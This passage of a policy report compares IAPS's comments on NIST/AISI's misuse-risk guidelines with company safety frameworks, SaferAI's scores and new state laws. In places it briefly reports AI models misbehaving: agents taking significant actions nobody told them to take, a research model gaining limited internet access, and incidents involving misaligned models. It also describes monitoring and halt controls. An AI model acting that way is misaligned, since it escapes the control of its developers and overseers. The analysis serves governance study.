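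MIRI wanted stricter thresholds, with specific numbers and third-party review, and asked for "red lines" in AI development. It agreed that evaluations were unreliable and warned that they could create a false sense of security, but concluded that uncertainty often calls for more caution.

The trade association SIIA, by contrast, objected that Objective 5 would lead people to expect developers to reduce the possibility of harm to zero, which would be especially hard for developers of open models. It was also concerned that the voluntary guidelines might become mandatory, because lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, as in Colorado.

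AISI's revisions on thresholds are closer to SIIA's position than to MIRI's. SIIA also asked for a marginal risk approach and guidance across the supply chain, and AISI provided both. But Objective 7 still calls for detailed public reports, which SIIA thought could expose companies to legal liability and help attackers. IAPS mostly asked for more detail and did not take a side in this dispute.

### Why IAPS cannot take the credit

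NIST said it had received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It did not say which comments led to which changes, and several groups had asked for the same things.

The lifecycle diagram is a good example. In its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, asked AISI to specify the timing of practices. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the group welcomed the added detail on timelines across the lifecycle and counted this among the changes that matched its advice. IAPS could make the same claim with equal justification. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, went further and said that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations".

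The changes may also have had causes unrelated to the comments. In October 2024, President Biden directed AISI in a national security memorandum to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. AISI cited the memorandum in the second draft as one of the grounds for the guidelines. The directive might explain some of the added material on biology and cyber attacks.

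AISI did not adopt the most distinctive of IAPS's six requests, a new objective with a proposed title and outline. A change that few others had requested would have been the best evidence of IAPS's influence. The requests that AISI partly met were more common. IAPS may have contributed to those changes, but the public record does not show how much.

### What happened to the guidelines

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. AISI had also based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act and the October memorandum, so the guidelines did not depend entirely on the order. NIST was still inviting comments, due by 15 March, when it updated its announcement on 4 February.

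IAPS does not seem to have commented on the second draft. Its list of consultation responses did not include one in September 2026. It did answer a White House request about national AI policy on 14 March 2025, with its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). The Center for AI Policy did comment on the second draft and asked AISI to restore the advice that companies decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it.

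NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026. In March 2026, the second draft was still the only version on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page. By October 2026, the office had changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in November 2026 the center had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House.

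NIST has nevertheless continued parts of the work in other documents. By June 2026, it had issued AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4, on monitoring after release. On 24 November 2026, it requested comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

One of the newer documents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is much closer to what IAPS had wanted on incident response. NIST wrote it with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It has ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They include shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting a system, and notifying the government. The resemblance to IAPS's 2023 process is again weak evidence of influence, because both drew on NIST's guidance on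 computer security incidents. The new practices also address a different problem, AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, mainly during training and testing. They don't cover criminals who deliberately misuse a released model.

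## How do company safety frameworks handle the same points?

Frontier safety frameworks generally use if-then rules. If a model has a particular dangerous capability, the company applies the safeguards it has set for that capability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to put filters on such a model, exempt only trusted users from them, and pay outsiders who find ways past them. It also adds security controls.

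The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft cited company safety frameworks only as references for listing threats. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wanted the institute to recommend that developers of the most capable models adopt one. IAPS did not discuss company frameworks in its public summary, so the comparison with its requests is this report's.

### The promise to pause

When IAPS commented in 2024, Anthropic was using the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. OpenAI (2023) introduced its own framework that December. It scored each model's risk after safeguards, and according to OpenAI (2025), only models that scored "high" or below could be developed further.

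On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its policy, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. It argued that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies do not.

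Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will continue the delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

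In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a fair reading of the old text, but the promise still had some force because Anthropic had to withdraw it publicly and give reasons.

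Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did not pause development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considered a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, though he wanted to slow down. He described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. A company can evidently hold back models without having promised to, but outsiders cannot count on it doing so.

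### Twelve frameworks scored

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), but six others, including Mistral AI, had not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already surveyed the frameworks' common elements without scoring them. According to Stelling and colleagues, frameworks typically cover how a company identifies and assesses risks, its thresholds and safeguards, when it would pause, and who makes the decisions.

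The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, then scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. They derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted them by importance. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

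Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the researchers called it aspirational. They assessed documents, not conduct, so a company with careful staff and a short policy would do badly. They did not judge whether the promised measures were any good, so a company could set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

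Results on individual subjects are more useful here than the totals, so the table shows those closest to IAPS's concerns. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025.

| Subject | Highest score | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|
| How often the company tests its models | Anthropic, 100% | 7 of 12 companies at 10% or less |
| Whether tests match a real attacker's methods | OpenAI, 90% | 5 at 0% |
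| Allowance for scaffolding and other later improvements | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | 7 at 10% or less |
| Measures against theft of the model | Amazon, 74% | xAI and Naver at 0% |
| Procedures for incidents | NVIDIA, 75% | At least 5 at 10% or less |
| Sharing of test results | Anthropic, 77% | Lowest score 0% |

None of the twelve companies stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, though OpenAI roughly quantified severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The practice on risk thresholds that AISI dropped from its second draft would therefore have gone beyond what any of the companies had published.

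### When companies test

IAPS wanted guidelines that followed a model through its life. Regular tests during development are one way to do that, and they can reveal a dangerous capability while the model is still in training. Anthropic earned full marks on testing frequency because it required new tests after either a set time or a set increase in computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, tested every three months or when performance increased sixfold.

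The main schedule in version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework is for Risk Reports. The company publishes one every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or automated research. If it concludes between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff may therefore use a model before the public learns of its dangers, though Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal use.

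OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in September 2026, because of the hacking ability of a model called Astra. It was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin had reported in August (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

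Two later statements extend OpenAI's checks to earlier stages of a model's development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

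OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, has separate sections for research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

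This is close to the arrangement IAPS asked for, and it includes a stage for use by the company's own employees, which Ee and colleagues left out of their six phases in 2023. But during research and internal use, OpenAI's main concern is a model that misbehaves. It places protection against misuse in the last stage, when the public gets access.

### Tools and scaffolding

OpenAI's assessment of Astra is a good example of what IAPS meant by affordances. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that "with the right tools and access" the model could, without human direction, find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. OpenAI was rating the model together with its tools and access. Testing the model alone might have led to a lower rating and weaker safeguards.

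Tools also improve after a model's release. Microsoft addressed this most directly by committing to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for progress in "fine-tuning and tooling". O'Brien and colleagues had recommended such repeat tests. Few of the companies track changes outside their own models, such as attackers' growing skill or the falling cost of getting dangerous work out of a model. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, at 50%, because it considers information from sources other than model tests.

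Anthropic's position has become less specific. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic accounted for widely available improvements when it assessed a model. In version 3.4, it commits to publishing its evidence about each model's capabilities, but says it cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This lets Anthropic adopt better tests as they appear, but outsiders must wait for a Risk Report to learn whether it tested with the tools an attacker would use.

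### Protecting the weights

Google DeepMind comes closer than AISI did to explaining which defences would stop which attackers. It uses RAND's security levels, which rank defences by the attackers they should withstand, and explains its choice of level for each dangerous capability. For example, it recommends much stronger security for a model that speeds up AI research, because thieves could use it to build more powerful models.

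Other companies describe their defences without explaining how strong they need to be. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security, including its encryption standards, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score for its measures. OpenAI described its defences for High models in detail but scored only 10% for defining what would count as sufficient protection. Hardly any company offered evidence that its defences would meet its own standard. Amazon scored highest on this too, with 50%, because it checks some of its defences with formal methods, which use mathematics to check systems.

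Anthropic now explicitly promises less than it recommends for the industry. One of its thresholds is a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For such models, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's fourth level, so that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Anthropic itself plans to cover a wider set of uses with protections at least as strong as those for less dangerous models. It may well do more, but it has not committed to the fourth level unilaterally.

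### Response and disclosure

The companies' best provisions on incidents cover things that AISI left out or weakened. NVIDIA committed to regular safety drills, whereas AISI's second draft recommends drills only where the risk justifies them. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic committed to developing procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access to models. OpenAI's account of its first framework included a team that monitors how people use its models, acts against violations and passes what it learns to its safety researchers. This resembles the post-incident learning IAPS wanted.

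These companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do in tests. They also need triggers based on what someone has already done with a model, like those O'Brien and colleagues proposed, because tests may miss something and safeguards may fail.

Monitoring can take a lot of computing power, even for a large company. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began introducing a new process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents involved misaligned models, so they are little evidence of how OpenAI would handle a criminal customer.

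On disclosure, Google DeepMind aimed to inform governments only if a model passed one of its thresholds and posed a material risk to public safety. It did not commit to publishing test results. Anthropic promised to publish summaries and to notify a relevant authority when a model needed stronger protection. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

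Anthropic gave outsiders more ways to criticise its decisions in the same year that it withdrew its promise to pause. Under version 3.4, outside reviewers of a Risk Report may publish their criticisms if they do not reveal confidential information, and their organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board, requests one. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. AISI, by contrast, had dropped independent recipients from its second draft.

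### What the law now requires

Some of what AISI suggested is now compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act also requires them to publish safety frameworks. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. What counts as a violation in California is still unclear, according to Stelling and colleagues.

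That uncertainty matters because companies have begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. It applies to models the company has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. Anthropic has had a separate compliance framework since December 2025. If regulators enforce only the compliance documents, a company could relax its voluntary policy without risking a fine.
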